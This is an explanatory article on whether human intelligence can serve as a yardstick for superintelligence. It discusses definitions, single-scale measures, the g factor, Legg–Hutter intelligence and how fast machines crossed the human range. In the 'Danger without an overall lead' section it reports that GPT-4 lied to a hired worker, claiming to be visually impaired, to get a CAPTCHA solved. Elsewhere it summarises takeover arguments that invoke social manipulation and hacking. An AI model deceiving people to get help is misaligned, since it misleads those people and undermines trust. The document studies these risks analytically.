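# Human intelligence as a reference point for superintelligence: analogies, disanalogies and limits

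## What superintelligence means and how people argue from the human case

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every field of thought. The idea goes back to the early decades of computing and is central to the debate over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could one day endanger humanity. Nobody has built such an intellect, so people who want to say what it could do argue from the one general intelligence they know well, their own. They use human ability as a mark on a scale, point to the brain as evidence that thinking machines are possible, guess at a machine's character from human character, and liken a future gap between machines and people to the present gap between people and apes. These arguments are separate, and any of them can fail without refuting the others.

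### Definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

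The usual definition now comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), whose book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". The intellect can be made of any material, biological or electronic, and need not be conscious. This definition is looser than Good's, because "virtually all" allows for exceptions and somebody has to decide which domains are of interest. The human standard is not quite constant either, since a later chapter refers to outperforming "the best current human minds". Bostrom's earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), had included general wisdom among the things a superintelligence would be better at. By 2014 Bostrom had separated wisdom from intelligence, allowing that a very intelligent organisation might run any business and invent any technology, and still get a few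 of the most important questions entirely wrong.

A program that is superhuman at only one thing is not a superintelligence. Bostrom's example is Deep Fritz, a chess program, which is smart only about chess. He uses "general intelligence" to mean common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence more abstractly, as the capacity to use information to reach goals in an environment. On this view, intelligence is more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers, and a narrow system covers only one or a few. The best chess program cannot find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car cannot make a chess move even with a board in view of its cameras.

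On this account, generality comes in degrees, and human intelligence is not fully general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that almost any human plan would quickly fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky. They would drop the labels "narrow" and "general" altogether. The labels are still useful for large differences, such as that between a chess program and a chess player who also drives, cooks and argues.

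### Three forms

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a post in an online reading group on his book, compares them to a baker who can improve by baking a cake faster, by baking more cakes or by baking better ones, and the comparison fits fairly well.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. A software copy of a person's brain running ten thousand times faster than the original could finish a four-year doctoral thesis in about three and a half hours. The outside world would seem so slow to it that a falling teacup would take hours to reach the floor, so Bostrom expects such a mind to prefer work it can do inside a computer.

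A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists now. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with today's technology and a million times today's population. If at least one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have at least 700,000 of them alive at once. A larger population helps most with problems that people can split into parts and check part by part. It is less clear whether discoveries would increase in proportion to the number of geniuses. One commenter under *Superintelligence 5* had counted significant advances per scientist and found a fall of three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Another replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries.

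A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in kind. For example, chimpanzees lack complex structured language, and intensive training by humans has not given it to them. More time or more chimpanzees would presumably not help either. A mind with a faculty that is as useful as language and that all humans lack would have a similar advantage over people. Bostrom also cites people with congenital amusia, who cannot recognise a simple tune but are otherwise normal. This suggests that some talents depend on special circuitry as well as general brainpower, and therefore that there may be talents for which no human has the circuitry.

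Bostrom holds that any of the three forms could in time build the other two. The human case bears more directly on speed and numbers, which extend a kind of mind everybody knows, than on quality. There is no example of quality above the human level, so Bostrom has to explain it through cases below that level, namely animals and people who lack a particular ability.

### Four ways of arguing from the human case

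The term "human-level" AI uses human ability as the standard for machines. Bostrom's graph of machine ability over time includes a "human baseline", fixed at about 2014, which represents the effective intellectual ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries. A higher line marks the combined ability of all humanity, and "strong" superintelligence lies far above that. Using human ability as a standard is sound only if one specifies which people set it and has a non-arbitrary way of combining different abilities into one level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that anyone has such a method, as part of a wider objection to ranking all minds on a single scale.

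The weighting of domains matters less for superintelligence, because a system far ahead of people in every domain is ahead under any weighting. When a system is ahead in some domains and behind in others, two reasonable weightings can put it on opposite sides of "human level".

The brain also serves as an existence proof, since it is a physical object with general intelligence. This argument is sound if the brain runs on ordinary physical processes that something else could in principle carry out, and if we conclude only that general intelligence is physically possible. People often go further. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1976 that birds, bats and insects had shown flight to be possible before engineers mastered it, and that examples of natural intelligence should likewise give "great confidence" that we will match them soon. Bostrom, who quotes the passage, replies that engineers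 have caught up with evolution in some things but lag far behind in others, such as self-repair and immune defence. Evolution's success sets at best an upper limit on how hard it is to produce intelligence, and that limit may be very high.

Bostrom estimates that simulating the nervous systems of a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 performed about 3 × 10^16. Evolution was not a search for intelligence, and a search designed for that purpose would need far less computation, but Bostrom cannot say whether the reduction would be five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

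Even the upper limit is uncertain, because any being that asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. We would observe the same thing if evolving intelligence took luck that occurs on only one planet in 10^30. These figures are not a forecast, since they concern a brute-force rerun of evolution and engineers have taken other routes. But they show how little we can infer from the existence of brains about how hard machine intelligence is to build or when it might arrive. The human brain also doesn't prove that anything much better can exist. Showing that requires a separate argument about what limits brains.

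A third habit is to take the human mind as a model of how any mind works. Good did so openly. He hoped to design the machine from a theory of the brain, and guessed that "Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". Part of this guess has held up, since Good expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and the leading AI systems run on artificial neural networks.

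The human case is a less reliable guide to motives. The Singularity Institute, an early AI risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dismissed as science fiction the idea that machines would come to resent their low status as a primate might. It worried instead about indifferent machines, which might need the resources that people live on. Bostrom also warns against picturing a superintelligence as a nerd who is clever but socially awkward.

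An inference from humans to machines is sound when the machine shares whatever produces the trait in humans. Resentment of low rank, for example, presumably comes from our history in primate groups, which no machine shares. Bostrom concluded in 2014 that feelings such as love, hate and pride would appear in an AI only through deliberate and expensive effort. Language models complicate this conclusion because they learn first from human writing and pick up human ways of talking about feelings as a by-product. We cannot tell from the analogy alone how much of the human motives they also pick up.

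The last argument is that machines will be to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. Bostrom uses this ratio to explain quality superintelligence, which would be at least as far above human intelligence as human intelligence is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Elsewhere in the book, he suggests that the gap may be more like the one between an average person and a beetle or a worm. The ratio supports a conclusion about power only if the difference in minds explains why humans dominate apes, and if there is reason to expect the next difference to be as large and to bring as much power. Neither condition is obviously met. Bostrom's own account of human dominance starts from a "modest advantage" in general intelligence, which then compounded as each generation built on the last, so part of the present gap comes from what earlier generations passed on. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence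 8*, another post from the reading group, the computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

### What hangs on the comparisons

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI depend heavily on whether an AI could overpower people. Nobody can test this safely, and there is no past case to consult, so people rely on comparisons with the human case. Bostrom observes in his preface that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and infers that the fate of humans would depend in the same way on a superintelligence. The chapter on AI takeover opens with the same reasoning, arguing that a slightly larger set of mental faculties made humans dominant on the planet, so anything with much greater intelligence would potentially be extremely powerful.

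People who doubt the danger also argue from the human case. They point out that the cleverest people rarely rule the rest, and that being a genius doesn't get someone out of a locked room. Much of the disagreement is about whether the gap between a superintelligence and us would be like the gap between a genius and an average person or the gap between a person and an ape. Switching from one comparison to the other can greatly change someone's estimate of the danger, even if they have learned nothing new about machines.

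Bostrom tries to avoid relying on a single measure of intelligence. If a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do, and it might only be good at intelligence tests. Bostrom instead lists six kinds of task that matter for power: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production. This list is more useful than a score, but judging how far an AI could get at any of these tasks still requires evidence about how ability turns into results.

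### Measuring a gap in strength

In two-player games the step from ability to results has a formula. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, gives each player a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power of −0.5 is 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 gives an expected score of 0.76. The other rows use the same calculation for wider gaps.

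| Rating gap | Power of ten | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |

A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much, and every further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. With an 800-point rating gap, the weaker player can expect about one point from a hundred games, perhaps from two draws.

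Only the difference between two Elo ratings is meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction, so a player rated 3,000 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1,500. The predictions also apply only to the game in which the players earned their ratings, played on equal terms. Bostrom sets Elo ratings aside for this sort of reason, since nobody is worried about a superintelligence's chances of winning at chess. Still, games are among the few areas where people can measure the gap between machines and the best humans and observe what happens when the weaker side gets a head start.

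### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI is now better than the best people in some fields and worse than ordinary people in others. It has helped to prove famous conjectures in mathematics, yet *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) found that leading models still make mistakes on questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of such easy questions right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time on repeated tries and close variants. Most of the errors were in visual perception. Some weaknesses do not last long. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system into an unfamiliar environment without stating the rules or the goal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that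 the model's successor had reached 100% by December with a special test setup.

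## Whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale

The single-scale view is the assumption that every mind, whether human, animal or machine, has a place on one line from less to more intelligent. People rarely defend it at length. They take it for granted when they plot "intelligence" against time, or when they draw the village idiot and Einstein as two nearby points on an axis that runs on to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call it the linear model and point out that "linear" describes how minds are ranked, not how fast machines improve. Forecasts of exponential growth and of steady growth both depend on a single scale, because without one there is no single quantity to grow.

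Saying that one mind is more intelligent than another requires only a ranking. Saying that an AI is "far above human" also requires a way to compare the sizes of gaps in intelligence. Elo ratings provide this within a single game, but nobody has an equivalent for minds in general. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence mostly avoids this problem because it requires a lead in virtually every domain. The problem remains for claims about "human-level" AI, or about a gap as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees.

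### The general factor

The best evidence for a single scale comes from human test scores. People who know many words also tend to be better than average at repeating strings of digits and recalling facts, although these tasks have little in common. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that one general ability, which psychologists now call g, explains such correlations. Statisticians estimate g by finding the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. In humans this sum typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

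The figure for language models is higher. The same paper compared 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and one component explained 90% of the variation. If n tests all correlate with each other to the same degree r, the share that one component explains is

share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

so a 90% share on five tests corresponds to an r of about 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model's score on one such test goes a long way towards predicting its scores on the other four. With a larger sample of 156 models and ten benchmarks, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75%.

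These results justify a rough ranking of language models, at least on what benchmarks test. But *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its finding partly as a flaw in current testing, since many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing. The choice of tests also matters. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming benchmark and a hard test of general knowledge, though some of its pairwise correlations may be based on as few as five models.

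*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that needed three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, so part of what looks like general ability may just be the effect of making models bigger. A defender of the single scale could accept this, since something that improves nearly every ability at once is arguably what "general intelligence" ought to mean.

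The harder problem is that a general factor describes differences within one population. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends the use of IQ and g in studying people, but in *Comments on General, Artificial, and Super-Intelligence* he calls g "completely irrelevant to AI" because it measures differences among humans within the narrow range they occupy. Arithmetic and vocabulary are correlated among people, but that correlation gives us no way to rank a pocket calculator, which is better at arithmetic than anyone alive and has no vocabulary.

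The factor found among language models doesn't help here either, because it is a different weighted sum from a different population, and nobody has a way to convert its units into those of human g. IQ scores are also limited because they only describe a person's standing relative to other people, with the average fixed at 100, as Legg and Hutter (2007) note in *Universal Intelligence*.

### The case against one ranking

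Chilson and Schwitzgebel mainly argue against using "human level" as the reference point for the rest of the scale. They object that it keeps shifting. People once regarded chess as a pinnacle of human intellect, but decided it was weaker evidence of intelligence after machines mastered it.

They also find the standard vague. To make it exact, someone would have to list every type of cognitive task, give each type a weight, score a system on all of them and combine the scores. One such model might give a system an intelligence level of 3.56, while another that is about equally plausible might give it a very different level. Suppose an AI scores 9 out of 10 in mathematics and 3 in vision, while a person scores 5 and 8. If mathematics counts for 70% of the total, the AI leads by 7.2 to 5.9. If vision counts for 70%, the person leads by 7.1 to 4.8.

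Using humans as the standard for general intelligence is arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at some human skills, such as spelling, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes are not the standard. Humans learn language easily but struggle with abstract logic, can hold very little in working memory and soon lose skills they don't practise. A scale built around humans gives extra weight to whatever our species happens to do well.

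These problems would matter less if a single capacity produced good performance across every domain. Measurements might still disagree a little, but there would be a right answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that humans come prepared for particular intellectual operations and have no all-purpose mechanism for thinking. They also give the example of vision. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but it is far from clear that this belongs to the same capacity as solving word puzzles. Yet a definition of general intelligence that excludes vision omits a large part of human cognition.

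Defining intelligence in terms of goals and environments makes it harder to measure on a single scale, because there are a great many of both and no neutral way to sort them into types or weigh the types. Psychologists also distinguish acquired knowledge (crystallised intelligence) from skill at unfamiliar problems (fluid intelligence), and no rule determines how much of one makes up for a lack of the other.

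This argument is convincing against a precise score but weaker against rough comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines are narrower than humans by "almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and a comparison that holds under almost any metric is not arbitrary. An adult also outranks a toddler under almost any metric. They say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that different abilities correlate weakly, but among language models abilities correlate strongly, at least on benchmarks. So a single ranking seems to work tolerably well for minds of similar build and badly for minds with very different profiles, such as those of people and machines.

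### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose asking how familiar an intelligence is instead of placing it on a single scale. The more a mind resembles ours, in its behavior or its internal workings, the more familiar it is. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses in most respects, but even octopuses, like us, have to find food and mates. AI is less familiar than either, and they expect it to combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same domain.

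Researchers can make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, mislabel a picture by altering it in a way that no person would notice. Some critics took this as proof that the programs had never learned the concepts. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found evidence for another explanation, that the programs respond consistently to features that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle as a blind spot, comparable to our own susceptibility to optical illusions, whereas a single scale of intelligence would place an AI that makes this mistake far below us.

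Current language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but even if these tests indicate a wider set of abilities in people, they don't necessarily do so in anything else.

The philosopher Susan Schneider had already criticised the usual sequence from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider 2024) describes chatbots as "savant systems", which far exceed people in some respects and have significant deficits in others. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also make up answers and tell users what they want to hear. (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who build on this idea, note that many autistic people find the concept of a savant deeply problematic.) Schneider calls both savant systems and superintelligences "hyperintelligent".

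Schneider uses the term "strict AGI" (artificial general intelligence) only for a system that matches the cognitive abilities of a normal human. A system could become superintelligent without passing through this stage, although many writers treat it as necessary. A savant system could lose its deficits one at a time while keeping its superhuman abilities, since a designer has no reason to remove those abilities just to satisfy a definition. Anyone waiting for humanlike AI as a warning sign would then miss the transition to superintelligence.

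Someone who believes in a single scale can accept this, because two climbers can take different paths up a mountain and both must pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who use this comparison, deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

The most ambitious attempt at neutral weights is the formula that Legg and Hutter published in 2007. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a sum:

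Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), over all environments μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward is limited.
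- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose this rule because it rewards agents for preferring simple explanations, as IQ tests also do. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

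The measure ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very low because it can do nothing outside one fairly complex environment. It ranks below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward, ranks highest, though no real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know where to put humans. Much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as a person. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

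The weights are not neutral, because K measures program length, which depends on the programming language (formally, on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the program). Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. That is harmless for many purposes, but the weights depend exponentially on K, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight about a millionfold. If a language had a one-letter command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments, and Deep Blue would rise in the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine, and that nobody has found an elegant solution.

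Later results were more damaging to the measure. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, explains that for any environment, one can choose a reference machine that makes performance in that environment alone determine an agent's score, to within an arbitrarily small margin. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that even AIXI, which Hutter had invented, can score poorly on the measure.

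In Leike and Hutter's construction, suppose that AIXI would begin by pressing a left-hand button. In one environment, pressing left first brings no reward ever again, while any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With another specially chosen reference machine, a program that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

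Nobody would choose such a machine except to make this point, so defenders can reasonably ask for a simple, natural one. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical test by sampling random programs from a simple reference machine. The test gave sensible results, and minor changes to the machine made no qualitative difference, but they tried only that machine and its variants.

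Even with a natural machine, the measure is strongly biased towards simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. The score may therefore have little to do with ability in medicine or engineering, which presumably take far longer programs to describe. Although the formula is exact, whoever chooses the machine is still deciding which environments matter.

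### Human groups on a scale made for machines

A more practical approach is to use test results. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind devised the "Rosetta Stone", a statistical method that estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark on a common scale. Researchers can use it to compare two models that never took the same test. The resulting numbers have no obvious meaning, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, added groups of people to the data as if they were models and drew a trend line through the leading models to estimate when AI reached each group's level.

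| Group | Score | When the trend line reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | no date given |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

A skilled generalist here is someone with an advanced education in a field other than the one tested. The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, with 2.81. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the projection for top performers is out of date.

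Most of the human groups in the table have only two to four data points. The level for top performers is based on two scores of 90%, one from a top player on the GeoBench benchmark and one from a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on a set of hard mathematics problems. One of the results for skilled generalists comes from a single doctoral student in computer science. The original studies also gave people different time limits, incentives and tools. The order of the groups is believable, but a few more results could easily change the distances between them.

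The ranking depends on which tests are included. For the main analysis, the lab removed 8 of 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and simple puzzles that people find easy. When those benchmarks were included, the average person ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

This inversion happens because a benchmark counts as difficult on this scale when AI models do badly on it. Models did badly on common-sense tests for years, so those tests count as difficult, even though average people do very well on them. The experts in the data had mostly taken hard science tests, where their marks were lower, and the lab had few expert scores on common-sense tests to offset those marks. When the lab assumed that experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%, most of the expert groups moved back above the average person. The average person's score was still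 too high, probably because the lab had no results for average people on the hardest tests.

Missing data therefore explains much of the inversion, which does not show that the average person outthinks the experts. But more data would not remove the underlying problem. A person who can answer doctoral-level chemistry questions can almost certainly answer common-sense ones, while models have often answered the chemistry questions correctly and failed the common-sense ones. If tasks that are harder for people can be easier for machines, a single scale of difficulty cannot match the order for both.

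The lab responded by dropping the tests on which the two orders clashed most. Its table fairly compares models with people, but only on technical problems that have definite answers. One reader objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs. The lab agreed that a model can match experts on a benchmark without being able to replace them at work, and it plans a version with several axes.

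### Whether human intelligence is general at all

Comparisons like these treat human intelligence as the standard case of general intelligence. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, rejected that idea on a podcast in December 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". His main example was chess, where he said "we suck" because we lack the memory to explore enough lines of play.

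Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system can "in theory" learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately systems of this kind. He responded to the chess example by saying that although Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, it is amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, as well as science and jumbo jets.

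LeCun and three colleagues set out the case more fully in February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people define generality by what humans can do and then cite humans as the prime example of it. Carlsen is good at chess compared with other people, but it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. They answer Hassabis that a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, whatever it could do in theory. They write that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots".

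Each side has chosen a standard that makes its conclusion easy to reach. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop could run any program, so generality in Hassabis's theoretical sense hardly distinguishes one mind from another. The share of all possible problems that a mind can handle is no better a test, because every finite system fails it and most of those problems have no pattern that anyone could learn or use.

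A more useful standard is how many real-world problems a mind can learn to solve with realistic resources. By that standard, humans are much more general than a chess program. Goldfeder and colleagues would presumably agree, since they say that people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". The invention of chess and jets is better evidence for Hassabis's view than the argument from computability, because evolution cannot have prepared anyone for chess or jets.

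Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace general intelligence as a goal with the speed at which a system learns new tasks. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, LeCun has since suggested that current language models are not intelligent, because real intelligence appears in solving new problems without prior training. Ranking systems by speed of learning could give very different results from ranking them by present performance. A language model that has read most of the internet would rank much higher on present performance than on speed of learning if it needed far more examples than a person to learn something new.

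### Danger without an overall lead

A machine with no definite place on a scale can still be harmful, because it needs only the abilities that a particular kind of damage requires. An AI that was better than any human at breaking into computers could shut down a hospital's network even if it could not reliably count the mugs in a picture. Goldfeder and colleagues observe that humans are specialised and still very useful, so AI can be powerful without being general, and the same reasoning applies to harm.

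Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as human and machine minds differ in architecture. If so, superintelligence in Bostrom's sense might never arrive, but AI systems could still outclass us at most of the abilities that matter for power.

A system with uneven abilities may fail at long projects even if it is brilliant at most of the parts. A plan with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works only about 35% of the time if any one failure ruins it. Opponents can also look for weaknesses, as people have done with positions that chess engines misjudge.

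But a system may be able to get help with the things it does badly. Schneider mentions that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and told the person that it was visually impaired. A gap in an AI's abilities therefore protects people less if the AI can easily get the missing ability from a person or another program.

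## How wide the range of human ability is

The human range is the span of performance on a task from the least able or untrained people to the best person alive. The smaller the share of possible performance it covers, the faster machines could pass through it and the further beyond it they could go. People have used brain anatomy and the record of machines that already outperform humans at some tasks to argue both that the range covers a small part of what is possible and that it covers most of it.

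### Yudkowsky's scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, used to draw a line in lectures from "village idiot" to Einstein. That is how intelligence looks to people who only deal with other people. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he replaces it with a longer line, on which a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left-hand end. The argument that people draw from this picture has four steps:

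1. Human brains share one design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by a few genetic "engine tweaks".
2. So the two are very close together on a scale that has room for every possible mind.
3. So an AI that reaches the village idiot's level will reach Einstein's soon afterwards.
4. The scale runs on far past Einstein, and so will the AI.

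Yudkowsky's essay is about where minds stand on the line and has little about dates. The blogger Scott Alexander spelled out the third step in 2017, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* on Slate Star Codex. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030, for all we know it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

The claim that machines would cross the human range quickly is independent of the claim that they could improve far beyond it. Einstein and the village idiot could be close together in ability and both be near the limit of what is possible. Or they could be far apart, and machines could take fifty years to get from one to the other and then keep improving for another five hundred.

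Yudkowsky's case that intelligence can go above the human level relies partly on science fiction. He puts things like a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet, at the right-hand end of his scale, and he admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His better evidence is that evolution shaped the human brain for hunting deer and arguing over the meat. The brain needs all its power to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, and he finds it amazing that Einstein could do physics with it. This is a reason to expect that intelligence can exceed ours, however much people differ from each other.

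Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, disagreed with the diagram when he saw it at a conference in 2006, saying that Einstein should be "way off on the right". A commenter in Overcoming Bias' *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?* guessed that Hofstadter thought the village idiot was closer to a chimp than to Einstein. Another reader noted that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. The reader offered this, perhaps in jest, as support for Yudkowsky, but it weakens the first step, because if shared parts place the mouse next to Einstein too, we can't use them to tell which gaps are small.

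### Faulty copies of a good design

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) accepts that human brains are nearly identical but denies that this implies anything about how fast AI will move through the range of human ability. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that all look the same, though some can go a few hundred miles an hour and others barely move. A hobbyist building a car from scratch sees how similar they are and mistakenly concludes that once the homemade car reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be very fast.

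The hobbyist is wrong because the slow cars are rocket cars with a broken part, such as a fuel tank. They already contain nearly all the design work a fast car needs, so repairing one takes an afternoon, whereas getting from the first car that moves to a rocket car takes about two centuries.

People may likewise differ in intelligence because some carry more harmful mutations than others. These mutations enter the population in every generation, and natural selection removes them gradually. If they affect intelligence, ability would vary widely however hard it was to design a better brain, so the spread is very weak evidence of how hard that is. Grace allows that the spread could be more informative if the harm from a typical mutation happened to match the difficulty of a typical design improvement.

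Grace also points out that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, and that AI passed the level of dead humans years ago but did not then quickly surpass living ones. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed and said this was her point, because brains can look alike and still differ in whatever makes them work.

Her objection removes one reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it doesn't show that the crossing will be slow. It also assumes that AI developers are in the hobbyist's position. The reader who objected to the point about dead brains also asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a design people already had. Grace replied that it would be strange for a field to have a good design but only broken copies of it. But developers have since improved language models partly by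 making the same kind of network bigger. That is closer to tuning an engine than to inventing one, so AI may be more like the slow cars in the yard than she expected.

In a reply to a comment, Grace said that she expected AI far beyond human abilities but couldn't see how the similarity of human brains supported that expectation.

There is also direct evidence that people differ a lot. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Similarly, the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners, even though their bodies have nearly the same design.

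None of this measures intelligence alone. A researcher's output also depends on training and motivation. Ten times the output does not necessarily require ten times the ability, and it is unclear what ten times the ability would mean.

### How long machines took

If the range of human ability is narrow, machines should cross it quickly. In a series of short studies, AI Impacts (2020) estimated how long machines took to do so in five tasks.

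| Task | Beginner level | Top human level or above | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| English draughts | between 1956 and 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional level) | about 20 |
| ImageNet (labelling pictures) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates when chess programs crossed the human range are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting point, a program rated about 800, from a graph that gives no source. It puts the end in 2006, when the engine Rybka reached a rating of 2902. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not prove that a machine is the stronger player overall.

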